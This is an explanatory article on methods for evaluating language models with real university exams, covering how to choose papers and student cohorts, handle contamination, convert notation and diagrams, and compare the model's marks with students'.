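# Using closed-book university exams to measure language models against students

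## What it means to give a language model a university exam

Researchers can measure a language model's abilities by giving it an exam that a university wrote for its own students. The model answers the questions, the university's staff mark the answers by their usual scheme, and the researchers compare its marks with the students'. Since the start of 2023, university teachers in the United States, Germany, Switzerland and Britain have run versions of this experiment in law, computer science, physics, psychology and mathematics. Some wanted to know how capable the models were, and others were worried about cheating.

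The forerunner of these studies took place at the University of Minnesota Law School. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, shortly before the autumn finals, and a group of professors agreed by email to try it on their own exams, as Nelson recounts in *Four Professors Reflect on their Globally Reported ChatGPT Experiment*. According to *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi, Hickman and colleagues, 2023), one author generated the essay answers and did no grading. The others graded these answers mixed in with exams from classes of 40, 19 and 75 students, without knowing which were ChatGPT's. A fourth exam, in taxation, was entirely multiple choice, so it did not need blind grading. The professors then removed the ChatGPT exams and recalculated the grading curve before settling the students' grades. Later studies kept much of this procedure but changed the subject, the model or the extent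 to which the model's answers were disguised.

### Terms

A general-purpose language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a model might assign "park" a probability of 5% and "store" 4% after the words "I walked to the". The model writes text of any length by predicting one word after another. Its developers then train it further on human judgements of its output so that it can hold a conversation and follow instructions. "General-purpose" means that they did not build it for a particular subject, such as law or algebra. Some newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, o3 and GPT-5.5, are reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer.

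Because the model draws its words by probability, the same question can produce a different answer each time. A response is one answer to one question, generated in a fresh conversation. Companies also replace their models often, so it is useful to test a model snapshot, a fixed, dated version that researchers can query again later.

A module is one taught course within a degree programme, usually with its own exam. In a closed-book exam, candidates work without notes or reference materials. An invigilated exam is supervised to prevent outside help. A script is one candidate's complete set of written answers to an exam paper. The mark scheme is the markers' instructions on what earns marks, and marking is blind if the markers do not know which scripts came from the model. The cohort is the group of students whose marks on the same papers are compared with the model's.

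At most UK universities, a mark of 70 out of 100 is the threshold for a first, the highest class of degree. Upper seconds start at 60, lower seconds at 50 and thirds at 40, which is also the usual pass mark. Some departments use only certain marks on the scale. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the scale used at the University of Reading, where a marker grading a single question can award 68 or 72 but nothing in between. American law schools commonly grade on a curve, with the class average fixed in advance (about a B+ at Minnesota), so a grade there reflects a candidate's standing in the class more than any absolute standard.

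### How an exam differs from a benchmark

Researchers usually measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer marks using stored answers. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà and colleagues, 2025) reviews the common ones. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and MATH has 12,500 harder problems. Marking them costs almost nothing, so a laboratory can run the whole set on every new model. But because a program does the marking, most of the questions must end in something it can check, such as a letter or a number.

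Questions from many exams can also be combined into a benchmark. LEXam, built by a team at ETH Zürich, contains 4,886 questions from 340 law exams across 116 courses, and more than half of the questions are long-form, according to The Faculty Lounge's *Another Paper on AI and Law School Performance* (2025). A LEXam score reflects a model's performance across this pool, so it does not show how the model would rank in a class of students who all took the same exam.

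Staff who mark an exam can give credit for reasoning as well as for the final answer. Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating undergraduate mathematics examinations in the era of generative AI*, found that ChatGPT generally did the intermediate algebra of a procedural question correctly but often got the final numbers wrong. These errors hardly affected its grade because numerical accuracy carried few of the marks. A program that compared only the final values would have marked the answers wrong. Proof questions are even less suited to such a program. In the algorithms course that Ding and colleagues used, students had to devise an algorithm, prove it correct and analyse its complexity, and there are many acceptable ways to do so. The graders' comments also showed where an answer rested on an unjustified claim, which could not be seen from the total mark alone.

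The exam also comes with a distribution of human marks on the same tasks, so the researcher can report a percentile rank, the percentage of the cohort that scored below a given mark. At Minnesota, a B in constitutional law put ChatGPT only 36th in a class of 40. Researchers can also compare the model with students on single questions. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) noticed that ChatGPT struggled with exercises on the workings of standard algorithms, which were among the easiest for their students, but did well on a dynamic programming exercise that the students found hard. The model's percentage correct alone would not have revealed this difference.

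Marking the answers takes staff time. For *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 teaching staff at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, who marked 3,732 answers at about five minutes each, or about 310 hours in total. These were a sample of the 33,904 open answers the team had generated, and they used GPT-4 to mark the full set. For *Exploring Durham University Physics Exams with Large Language Models*, Yeadon and Halliday (2023) put about 2,410 questions to OpenAI's models but had enough staff to mark only 593.

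Exams are also short. On a mathematics exam with four long questions, each is worth about a quarter of the marks, so misreading one can change a model's result substantially. Law professors at the University of Maryland have graded OpenAI's models on their finals in successive years, and a year's results consist of eight grades. In TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), the professors warn that the lack of improvement between two models may be noise in a small sample.

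A university exam compares the model with students at only one university. Choi and colleagues pointed out that 99% of Minnesota's 2022 law graduates passed the bar exam at the first attempt. A model near the bottom of that class ranks low among strong students, and the same answers might have ranked higher elsewhere.

### Three uses of the same marks

Researchers have used exam marks to study how able a model is, whether an exam is still safe to run without supervision, and whether markers notice work that a model produced. It is hard to answer all three questions with one experiment, even though the data look alike, because they require conflicting designs. Sometimes a precaution needed to answer one question will invalidate the answer to another.

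To compare a model's ability with that of students, the students' marks have to reflect their own work. If students use ChatGPT at home, the model is partly being compared with itself, and Ding and colleagues concede that they could not rule this out in their two-week take-home exams. The exam questions should also be new to the model. If the questions or their solutions were in its training data, a problem known as contamination, the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Bordt and von Luxburg wrote a new exam, but very similar exercises were all over the internet, and they declined to conclude from the result that ChatGPT understood computer science. Researchers should also use a typical response from the model, because picking the best one adds a human's judgement to the model's.

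An experiment to test whether an exam is safe from students using a language model should imitate what they would do, which might include trying several prompts and keeping the answer that looks best. Borges and colleagues used eight prompting strategies and scored the results in two ways. The first took the most common answer, to represent a student who knew nothing of the subject. The second counted a question as solved if any strategy solved it, to represent a student who could recognise a right answer on sight. GPT-4 scored 65.8% by the first method and 85.1% by the second, a gap due entirely to the assumption about the student. Contamination, the presence of similar questions in a model's training data, matters much less for this purpose. Yeadon and Halliday argued that a model that answers well because of contamination is still useful to the student who consults it.

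A low estimate of a model's score can be enough to show that an exam needs supervision. Walker and colleagues called their result a "crude lower bound" because they used one short prompt and gave the model no lecture notes. If the model already earns an average student's marks under those conditions, better prompting only strengthens the case for supervising the exam. A lower bound is less useful for measuring ability, because the model's real level lies an unknown distance above it. It is also a poor basis for ranking two models if one of them had the better prompt.

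EPFL's *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024) distinguishes assessment vulnerability, meaning that a model can game an assessment, from educational vulnerability, meaning that students who rely on a model bypass the steps through which they would normally learn. Marks on a model's answers are evidence only about assessment vulnerability, because no student took part in producing the answers.

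To measure how often markers detect a model's answers, researchers must leave in anything that might reveal a model wrote them. Scarfe and colleagues submitted 63 sets of GPT-4 answers, almost unedited, through fake student accounts to test whether markers would flag them under the university's ordinary misconduct procedure. They kept the model's share of submissions at around 5%, partly because a large batch of similar answers might have stood out. The markers missed 94% of the GPT-4 submissions. At UCL (University College London), Walker and colleagues copied the model's answers out by hand, and at ETH Zürich, Ding and colleagues removed surplus headings and restated questions. These changes keep markers' prejudice about AI from affecting the marks, but they also mean the experiments can't be used to estimate how often markers would recognise unaltered AI answers.

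The Maryland professors wanted to test both how well the model performed and whether they could detect its answers. Their plan, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)*, was to tell the model to make occasional spelling and grammar errors, grade its answers blind, and then try to identify which answers were the model's. This is a fair test of whether graders can catch a student who is hiding the model's help, but it is less suited to measuring the model's ability because some of the errors would be there on instruction.

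### The main studies

Seven studies or series supply most of the evidence, and the university's name is a convenient label for each. Dates are those of publication.

| Study | Date | Subject | Level | Model | Cohort | Exam conditions | Blind marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tübingen: Bordt and von Luxburg | March 2023 | Algorithms | Second year | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), then GPT-4 | About 200 | Written exam; one handwritten A4 sheet allowed | Yes for GPT-3.5, no for GPT-4 |
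| Durham: Yeadon and Halliday | June 2023 | Physics | First year to master's | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Average student marks only | In-person papers to 2020, then COVID-era papers, some open-book | No |
| Reading: Scarfe and colleagues | June 2024 | Psychology | All three years | GPT-4 | 1,134 submissions in five modules | Take-home, 2.5 or 8 hours | Yes |
| EPFL: Borges and colleagues | 2024 | Science and engineering, 50 courses | Bachelor's, master's, online | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Student averages for 197 questions | Questions from past exams, assignments and exercises | Staff sample blind only to model and prompt |
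| ETH: Ding and colleagues | May 2025 | Algorithms | Third year | GPT-4o, o1-preview | 134 and 122 | Two-week take-home | Yes |
| UCL: Walker and colleagues | September 2025 | Mathematics | First year | GPT-4o (chatgpt-4o-latest) | 128 | Closed-book, invigilated | Yes |
| Maryland: TaxProf Blog | 2025 | Law | Law school | o3 | Not reported | Spring finals | Not fully |
| Maryland: TaxProf Blog | 2026 | Law | Law school | GPT-5.5 | Not reported | Spring finals | Not reported |

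The UCL study comes closest to having a model and a class answer the same closed-book papers, and it covers a whole year of a degree. The researchers took the eight exams for the core first-year mathematics modules of 2024–25, which had 33 multipart questions, and converted each question to plain text. In March 2025 they submitted every question to the model eight times and kept the first five complete responses. During the main exam period they copied these by hand into 40 scripts, five for each exam, and uploaded scans to the department's marking system. Staff marked them along with the students' scripts and, as far as the researchers know, did not realise that any came from a model. The researchers compared the results with those of the 128 students who had sat all eight exams. Because the model had answered each question separately, they could also combine the marks for individual responses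 into composite scripts. With five responses to each question, a four-question paper has 625 possible composites. The study's stated aim was to find out whether such exams would keep their value if students sat them unsupervised with access to a chatbot. Its data are also useful for judging ability, because the students sat the exams closed-book and the model's scripts were disguised.

### The steps in order

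The work follows much the same sequence whatever its purpose, and early mistakes are hard to repair later. For example, if the model never received a diagram that a question depends on, careful marking will not make up for it.

1. Choose the papers, and a cohort that sat them under known conditions.
2. Prepare the questions, putting notation and diagrams into a form the model can process and deciding how to handle parts that depend on earlier answers.
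3. Write the prompt, and settle which course materials and tools the model may have.
4. Generate several responses to each question, with a rule fixed beforehand for incomplete ones.
5. Turn the responses into scripts and have staff mark them blind, mixed in with the students'.
6. Compare the model's marks with the cohort's, question by question and over whole papers.
7. Decide what the comparison supports saying about the model.

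## Choosing the papers and the student cohort

Choosing an exam paper also means choosing a cohort, because the students' marks are useful only if the students answered the same questions as the model. The best choice is a new exam that a whole class has sat under supervision. Few studies have had one, and each compromise biases the comparison for or against the model.

### Why the students' exam should be invigilated

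In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, gave his welfare economics class a take-home midterm. He usually holds exams in person, but some students were still shaken by a shooting on campus in December. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026), the rules made the exam closed-book, but nobody supervised it. The median mark was 98, and 40 of the 86 students scored 100. Averages in earlier years had ranged from 65 to 85, and Serrano had made this exam harder than usual. One problem had a simple direct proof, but many students gave the same convoluted argument by contradiction that ChatGPT produced. Some students who often study together also handed in identical work, so AI may not have been their only source of help.

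Serrano then held the final in person. Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, gives the average as 96 on the midterm and 48 on the final, the lowest in the course's history. But 86 students sat the midterm and only 59 sat the final. Gioino says all 27 missing students dropped the course, 22 of them after scoring 100 on the midterm. TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* reports that 18 dropped it and nine did not turn up, and puts the final average at 48.6. Their absence does not explain the fall, because even if all 27 had scored 100 on the midterm, the other 59 must have averaged about 94 on it and so lost roughly 45 points or more on average.

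It is harder to say how much of the drop was due to AI, because the final was a different exam. The course had also drawn 86 students instead of the usual 30, and Serrano suspected that many had come for the take-home exams, so the class may have been weaker than earlier ones. Students who relied on a chatbot early in the term may also have learned less.

The midterm marks would be useless as a human reference. A model that scored 90 on the midterm would have ranked in the bottom half of the class, while a 90 on the final would have put it close to the top student, who apparently scored 95. Even a perfect midterm score would have placed it at only the 53rd percentile, because just 46 of the 86 students scored below 100.

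The problem goes well beyond one class. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* summarises a University of California, Berkeley study of more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university. In courses heavy on writing and programming assignments, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and the effect was concentrated in unsupervised homework. Classroom exams can also be unsupervised. Gioino notes that Princeton students sat exams without proctors until July 2026, under a 133-year-old honour code.

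At ETH, the students had two weeks to complete take-home exercises and could use the internet. Ding and colleagues argue that any use of AI would have inflated the students' marks, which makes o1-preview's rank among them more impressive. This argument holds for a model that did well, but GPT-4o's low rank could be partly due to students who had help from a better model. The course also included written in-person exams, which the researchers left out. These could have provided a supervised cohort, although the take-home exercises were hard even for students with all the course materials. A supervised exam lasts only a few hours, which limits how difficult its problems can be.

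Supervision makes it likely that the marks are the students' own, but the students may know less than earlier classes did. The Decoder also describes a study of more than 26,000 school students in central China. Six months after the students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their exam scores had fallen by 20%. At Brown, the economics lecturer Sylvia Kuo told The Brown Daily Herald that exam scores in her course had dropped over the past year, although the content of the exams had stayed roughly the same for more than a decade. If this decline is widespread, the same answers from a model would rank higher against a class of 2026 than against a class of 2019. Researchers can check for a decline by comparing their cohort's average with the module's averages from before 2023.

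### New papers, past papers and near-copies

Even in a closed-book exam, a model can use whatever it retained from its training, so Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, describes such an exam as effectively open-book for the model. It is fair for the model to use general knowledge of the subject, since students acquire that too. The concern is contamination, which occurs when the training data include the exam's questions or others so similar that their solutions carry over.

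The surest way to keep an exam out of the model's training data is to test the model before anyone could have published the exam. Bordt and von Luxburg put their questions to ChatGPT on 16 February 2023, the day of the exam. Walker and colleagues generated their answers before UCL's main exam period. Barring a leak, neither exam could have been in the training data. This requires sending a live exam to an outside company, so the exam board has to agree, in addition to any ethics approval.

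Researchers can compare the date of a past paper with the model's training cut-off, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A paper set after the cut-off should be absent from the training data, but the published cut-off may describe only the first and largest stage of training, and test questions can enter later. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers make public. In a dataset from a late stage of training, they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The developers had reported Olmo 3's score on that benchmark, and have since corrected the error.

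Publishing a new exam paper also exposes it to later models. Bordt and von Luxburg printed their whole graded exam in an appendix, and Ding and colleagues released all eight exercises with sample solutions. This lets other people check the marking, but anyone who repeats the experiment with a later model has to assume it may have trained on the answers. One compromise is to delay publication until researchers have tested all the planned models.

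Durham's papers from 2018 to 2022 were older, but only people with a university account could open them or their model solutions. Yeadon and Halliday therefore considered it much less likely that the models had memorised them. A login is weaker protection than a new paper, because any student with access can post a question elsewhere. It also doesn't keep models from seeing similar questions from other universities, and Yeadon and Halliday thought the models had plausibly seen some.

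Near-copies of exam exercises are hard to avoid when the topics are standard. The Tübingen exam's exercises were new, but many similar ones were online because the exam covered sorting, graph traversal and dynamic programming, which universities worldwide teach in much the same way.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how common such near-copies are and how much they affect scores. They counted a training example as a "semantic duplicate" of a test question if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, whatever the wording. They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data look mostly for matching text, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They then trained models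 on rewritten versions of questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at about the rate at which duplicates occur naturally. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on the MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the added training data. In controlled experiments, such gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks.

These experiments used small models and standard benchmarks, so the figures do not transfer directly to university exams. They do suggest that a new exam paper may be only a partial safeguard if the module's past papers are online, because a lecturer's questions tend to be similar from year to year. Students also practise on past papers and presumably benefit in a similar way, so this familiarity is arguably fair when ranking a model within a class. It is more of a problem when researchers want to infer from the mark how the model would handle unfamiliar mathematics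 or law.

### The two ETH probes

Ding and colleagues looked for signs that o1-preview got its marks from solutions it had seen in training. One sign came from an exam question about the satisfiability problem. The problem gives a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can be true or false. Each clause offers alternatives, such as "x is true or y is false", and the aim here is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. A method for finding good approximate solutions is well documented, so the instructor had rewritten the question in terms of circuits to stop students from looking it up. The list of clauses became a "NOT-OR circuit", each clause an "intermediate wire", and the number of satisfied clauses the "output current". o1-preview identified the underlying problem and gave a strong solution, while GPT-4o struggled.

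This is good evidence that a capable model can recognise a known problem despite new terminology. It is weaker evidence of recall, because anyone with a thorough understanding of satisfiability could also recognise the problem. GPT-4o was presumably trained on the same public material but did not manage to use it. Giving both models the original version as well would have shown whether the new terminology lowered their marks.

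For the other probe, the researchers wanted a problem whose solution could not have been in the training data. They used an exercise from the previous year's exam that originally came from a book. The book and its list of corrections both stated the problem incorrectly, and the book gave no solution. The researchers could not find a solution online either.

The exercise is about perfect matchings, which are ways of pairing off all the points of a network along its links. Each link gets a random direction, a matrix records the directions as +1 and −1, and D is the determinant of that matrix. In part (a) students prove that the average value of D is the number of perfect matchings. In part (b) they prove that

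average of D² = Σ 3^a(M₁, M₂),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of perfect matchings M₁ and M₂, and a(M₁, M₂) is the number of closed loops that the two matchings form together. Part (c) asks for a randomised algorithm that estimates the number of matchings, and part (d) for networks on which the algorithm would be too slow.

The 3 in part (b) comes from a counting argument. Each loop can arise from six pairs of terms in the two determinants and from two pairs of matchings, which leaves three pairs of terms for each pair of matchings. The need for a 3 was clear from the question, and o1-preview attributed it to two orientations of the loop "plus one subtle additional contribution", which the grader marked as the wrong reason. o1-preview also did not show why all the other terms cancel.

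The graders faulted only part (b) of o1-preview's answer. The researchers had found no published solution to the other parts either, so the lack of one cannot fully explain the failure. Part (b) may just be the hardest, and students' marks on the same exercise would help to settle that. The exercise also may not have been new to the model, even though a web search found no solution, because it had already been on an exam and students on the course have access to past exercises and their solutions.

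Ding and colleagues hypothesize that o1-preview relied on similar solutions, but say their evidence is not conclusive. A better test would use many pairs of questions that students found equally hard, where only one question in each pair has close copies online. If a model consistently did better on the questions with online copies, recall would be a likely reason.

### How much of the curriculum to cover

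A model's standing relative to students can vary widely between modules. At UCL, its average was 22.5 marks above the students' in Multivariable Calculus and 13 marks below theirs in Integration. It was ahead in five of the eight modules and behind in three. A team that tested only one module could have reported that the model was far better than first-year students, or clearly worse. Walker and colleagues attribute part of the lead in Multivariable Calculus to a single programming question, which the model answered essentially perfectly.

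Researchers who use all the exams from a whole year don't have to choose which modules to include. Those who can manage only one exam should at least use all of it. Bordt and von Luxburg criticised earlier evaluations for testing ChatGPT on selected parts of exams, for example by leaving out questions with images. They also wrote their exam before they thought of the experiment, so they could not have tailored the questions to the model's strengths or weaknesses.

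Durham's coverage depended on which staff had time to mark. Of 84 exams, 42 had at least one section marked. The 593 marked questions were a quarter of the total given in the paper's text, but nearly half of the 1,280 given in its abstract. The researchers made sure every level of the degree was represented, but the first year contributed only 22 questions. One master's-level module, Advanced Condensed Matter Physics, supplied 554 of the 2,504 available marks. In three modules, totalling 117 questions, only GPT-4's answers were marked, so the overall averages for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are based on different sets of questions. When marking time is short, it is better to draw a random sample of complete papers from each level and mark every model's answers to them.

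Optional questions make it harder to compare a model with students. Suppose students choose three questions out of five, each worth 20 marks, and the model would score 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6. Its average over all five is 60%, but its best three give 75%. The 60% figure is unfair to the model because students usually try to pick questions that suit them, while the 75% figure is too generous because it assumes the model always chooses perfectly. Comparisons on single questions are also skewed, since the students who attempted a question are mostly those who felt able to answer it. Papers with only compulsory questions avoid these problems. If there are none, researchers can ask the model to choose its questions before it answers them.

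The paper should also be hard enough to separate strong students from average ones. On one ETH exercise, more than three quarters of the students got full marks, so even a perfect answer had a percentile rank below 25. Such an exercise can show that a model is weak, but it cannot distinguish a strong model from an ordinary student.

### Who belongs in the cohort

Some classes are unusual because of who chooses to take them. The ETH course is a core part of the major in theoretical computer science, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it attracts a more specialised group than a typical undergraduate course. A model's rank in that class therefore probably understates how well it would rank among computer science students in general. This self-selection is less of a problem in compulsory first-year modules.

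Researchers also exclude some students. Walker and colleagues needed a full-year average for each student, so they left out anyone who had missed an exam, and they used the same restricted group to compare results on single modules and questions. If the absent students tended to be weaker or less engaged, excluding them raised the students' averages and made the model look slightly worse. It would be better to use the restricted group only for the full-year comparison and to include everyone who sat the exam when comparing results on a single module.

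Students sitting a real exam have revised and have a reason to try, which may not be true of volunteers who answer test questions for a small payment. The incentive still varies, and a student who needs only a pass may stop working well short of their best. Three of Serrano's students scored zero on the final, which may mean that they barely attempted it. Researchers should decide how to treat nearly blank scripts before they see the model's marks.

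Students' marks on the same paper are much more informative than a historical average for the module. Yeadon and Halliday compared the models with students' average module marks from 2018 to 2021. Such an average hides differences in difficulty between years, and exams make up only part of a student's grade at Durham. The periods also did not always match, since the Theoretical Astrophysics papers were from 2021 and 2022. These flaws matter little where the gap is large, and GPT-4 was considerably below the student average on the vast majority of exams. But it was close to the average on Theoretical Astrophysics and Foundations of Physics 3A, and a historical average is too crude to show whether GPT-4 or the students did better on those. A percentile rank also cannot be calculated without individual students' marks.

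A percentile rank depends on the group used for comparison, even when the data on individual marks are good. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in around the top 10% on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers that is half multiple-choice and half written. Martínez found no source for the percentile in OpenAI's report. The figure roughly matched a chart for people who took the Illinois bar exam in February, most of whom were retaking it after failing in July. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 and compared it with the scores of other groups.

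| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February and July figures for the whole exam come from Illinois charts. For first-time candidates, Martínez assumed normally distributed scores with a mean of 287.6 and worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. By this estimate, 62% scored below 298 and 31% scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Among those who passed, the share who scored below 298 is therefore (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or about 45%. The paper's abstract gives 48%, the value its table lists for a score of 300.

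A university can avoid these assumptions because it has every student's mark, but it still has to choose which students to compare the model with. Many universities hold resit exams for students who failed the first time, and a model would look better against them, just as GPT-4 did against the February candidates. To show how the model would place in the class, the natural group is everyone who sat the paper for the first time. A claim that the model matches people who have mastered the material should be tested against those who passed, or even those who got a first. If the university publishes the full distribution of marks, readers can work out the model's rank in whichever group they care about.

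### A checklist for selecting papers

1. Choose a closed-book exam with invigilators in the room, and ask the department how strictly they enforced the rules.
2. Use a paper that students have not yet sat, or one from after the model's training cut-off. Get the exam board's permission before sending it to a company's model.
3. Ask the lecturer which questions come from textbooks or past papers, search online for the rest, and record the results before marking starts.
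4. Take every paper from one year of the degree. If there are too few markers, draw complete papers at random from each level.
5. Prefer compulsory questions, or fix a rule for how the model chooses.
6. Check earlier years' marks, and avoid papers on which many students score full marks.
7. Obtain each student's marks on each question, before any scaling.
8. Decide in advance how to treat resits, absences and nearly blank scripts.
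9. Keep the questions and solutions offline until every planned model has answered them.

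## Preparing questions: notation, diagrams and linked parts

Researchers have to convert a paper exam into text, images or both before giving it to a language model. The conversion can make a question harder or easier than the one the students answered.

### Notation and extraction

Many university exams in mathematics and physics start out in LaTeX, a text code for typesetting. The author types commands, and a program compiles them into a formatted page. The integral of x² from 0 to 1, for example, is

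`\int_0^1 x^2 \, dx`

Here `\int` produces the integral sign, `_` and `^` attach the limits and the exponent, and `\,` adds a thin space. Language models can read this code directly and write their answers in it.

The lecturer's source file is the best starting point, but researchers must delete any solutions it contains. Text copied from a PDF often loses its formatting, so 2¹⁰ becomes 210. For *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini 1,203 problems from a standard textbook. They could copy the words and ordinary numbers from the PDF, but had to retype the equations, the Greek letters and some of the units. One wrong exponent can make a question unanswerable, so a second person should compare the compiled version with the printed exam.

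At Durham, Yeadon and Halliday had too many questions to convert by hand, so they wrote scripts that searched the exams' LaTeX files for the patterns that mark out a question. A typical paper had four to six numbered questions, each with four to eight lettered parts, some of which split further into roman-numeral items. The scripts sometimes picked up stray formatting commands. GPT-3.5 then repaired any LaTeX that would not compile. Finally, the researchers inspected every question and corrected about 5% by hand. A manual check is essential here because a model that repairs a question's formatting can also change its content.

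LaTeX also caused problems in the models' answers. About 12% of the questions needed at least one retry because the answer failed to compile. After three unsuccessful retries, the marker saw only a "Compilation failed" message. This happened to 3.04% of GPT-3.5's responses and 0.33% of GPT-4's. If those responses scored zero but would otherwise have earned the model's average, they lowered GPT-3.5's score by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with a gap of nearly 11 points between the two models. The loss is small, but it doesn't reflect the models' ability in physics, and a person reading the raw code could have recovered most of these answers.

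Some exam questions are defective even before conversion. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026) excluded seven of 440 multiple-choice questions in electrical and computer engineering because their wording or figure was ambiguous. They did this before querying any model, so the models' answers could not influence the choice.

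They also gave four models every question in both Persian and English. Overall accuracy was similar in the two languages, with English scores between 0.2 percentage points lower and 2.5 points higher. But each model answered between 14% and 20% of the questions correctly in one language and incorrectly in the other. Each version was run only once, so some of these differences would probably have appeared if the same version had been run twice. A translated exam may therefore give a reliable overall score but be a poor guide to how a model does on individual questions.

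### Linked parts

Exam questions often have parts that build on each other, with instructions such as "using your answer to part (a)". Yeadon and Halliday first sent each part with the earlier parts and the model's answers to them, but because of the retries, the conversations soon exceeded the length OpenAI's interface allowed. They then sent every part on its own and asked the markers to record a "question error" wherever the model lacked information it needed. These records help separate marks lost through the procedure from marks lost through bad physics, but the model still faced a different question from the one the students answered.

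Walker and colleagues sent each UCL question whole, with all its parts. In one question on number theory, students first had to solve 7x ≡ 1 (mod 40), which means finding a number x such that 7x leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. The answer is 23, because 7 × 23 = 161 = 4 × 40 + 1. A later part asked for a y such that y⁷ ≡ 12 (mod 41). Fermat's Little Theorem states that y⁴⁰ ≡ 1 (mod 41) for any y that is not a multiple of 41. Raising both sides of the equation to the power 23 therefore gives

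12²³ ≡ y¹⁶¹ = (y⁴⁰)⁴ × y ≡ y (mod 41),

and y is 35. ChatGPT consistently solved the first part and recognised that the theorem would help with the later one. But it often ignored its earlier result, tried to work it out again and confused 40 with 41, which left it with few marks. The earlier part was in the same message, so this was a mathematical failure. If the researchers had sent the parts separately, they could not have ruled out missing information as the cause.

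Current models accept messages long enough to hold a whole exam paper, so there is now little reason to split a question. Researchers who send the parts one at a time should keep them in one conversation, so that the model works from its own earlier answers. Supplying the official answer to part (a) would keep the model's mistakes there from affecting later parts, an advantage the students did not have.

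### Whole pages or separate questions

Giving a model a scan of the exam is much quicker than typing out the questions. In *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test*, Ga and Chang (2025) measured how this shortcut affects the models' scores. They used the Earth Science I exam from November 2024, which has 20 questions with five options each and relies heavily on graphs, maps and diagrams. They gave three models the exam in three forms.

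| Input | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pages as images | 28% | 14% | 8% |
| One image per question | 56% | 16% | 18% |
| Typed text with separate images | 68% | 22% | 20% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mark more than doubled when it was given the same questions as typed text instead of whole pages. Testing it only on whole pages would have put its mark not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The prompt told the models to write out each question before answering it, which exposed some of the misreadings. For example, GPT-4o, given whole pages, took a question about the spectra of galaxies to be about meteorites. The two weaker models did no better than guessing even with typed text, so poor input was not their only problem. Each question was worth 4% or 6% of the marks, so differences of that size in the table mean little.

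Ga and Chang also classified the 36 answers that were still wrong with typed text. They attributed 43% to errors of perception that typing the text had not removed, such as misreading a value on an axis or misunderstanding the symbols in a diagram.

Later models also have trouble with raw pages. In *LiveK12Bench*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) selected questions with complicated layouts from Chinese high-school exams and gave the models full-page images and a question number. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% correctly and GPT-5 about 50%, which the paper compares with 88.3% and 82.7% for typed questions with cropped images. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the two higher figures match the models' accuracies on all the mathematics questions in one release of the benchmark and so may not describe the same set of questions.

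### Three ways to supply a diagram

Even with the text typed, researchers have to choose between giving a diagram as drawing code, as a written description or as an image.

Bordt and von Luxburg gave ChatGPT the figures in the Tübingen exam as drawing code. The figures were written in TikZ, an extension of LaTeX that draws pictures from text commands, so they could give the entire exam to a version of ChatGPT that accepted only text. One figure showed a tree of numbered circles. Its code nested the commands for each circle inside those for the circle above it, so the model received the structure of the tree directly. Students can see the same structure at a glance, so the code probably gave the model little advantage on that figure.

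Code for graphs of functions can give away more. If a question shows a curve and asks for its equation, the code might plot `x^2-4*x+3`, which is the answer. Even when the code does not contain the answer, it usually contains exact coordinates that students would have to estimate from the axes.

At UCL, only one question referred to a diagram. Walker and colleagues replaced it with a detailed description and judged that ChatGPT's comprehension did not suffer. However, a description can do part of the candidate's work. For example, a question might show a circuit diagram with two 6-ohm resistors side by side, followed by a 3-ohm resistor, and ask for the total resistance. The description "two 6-ohm resistors in parallel, in series with a 3-ohm resistor" leaves only arithmetic (the pair is equivalent to 3 ohms, so the total is 6 ohms), whereas a student given the diagram must also recognise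 which resistors are in parallel. A more neutral description would list which points each resistor connects, but the model still wouldn't have to trace the wires.

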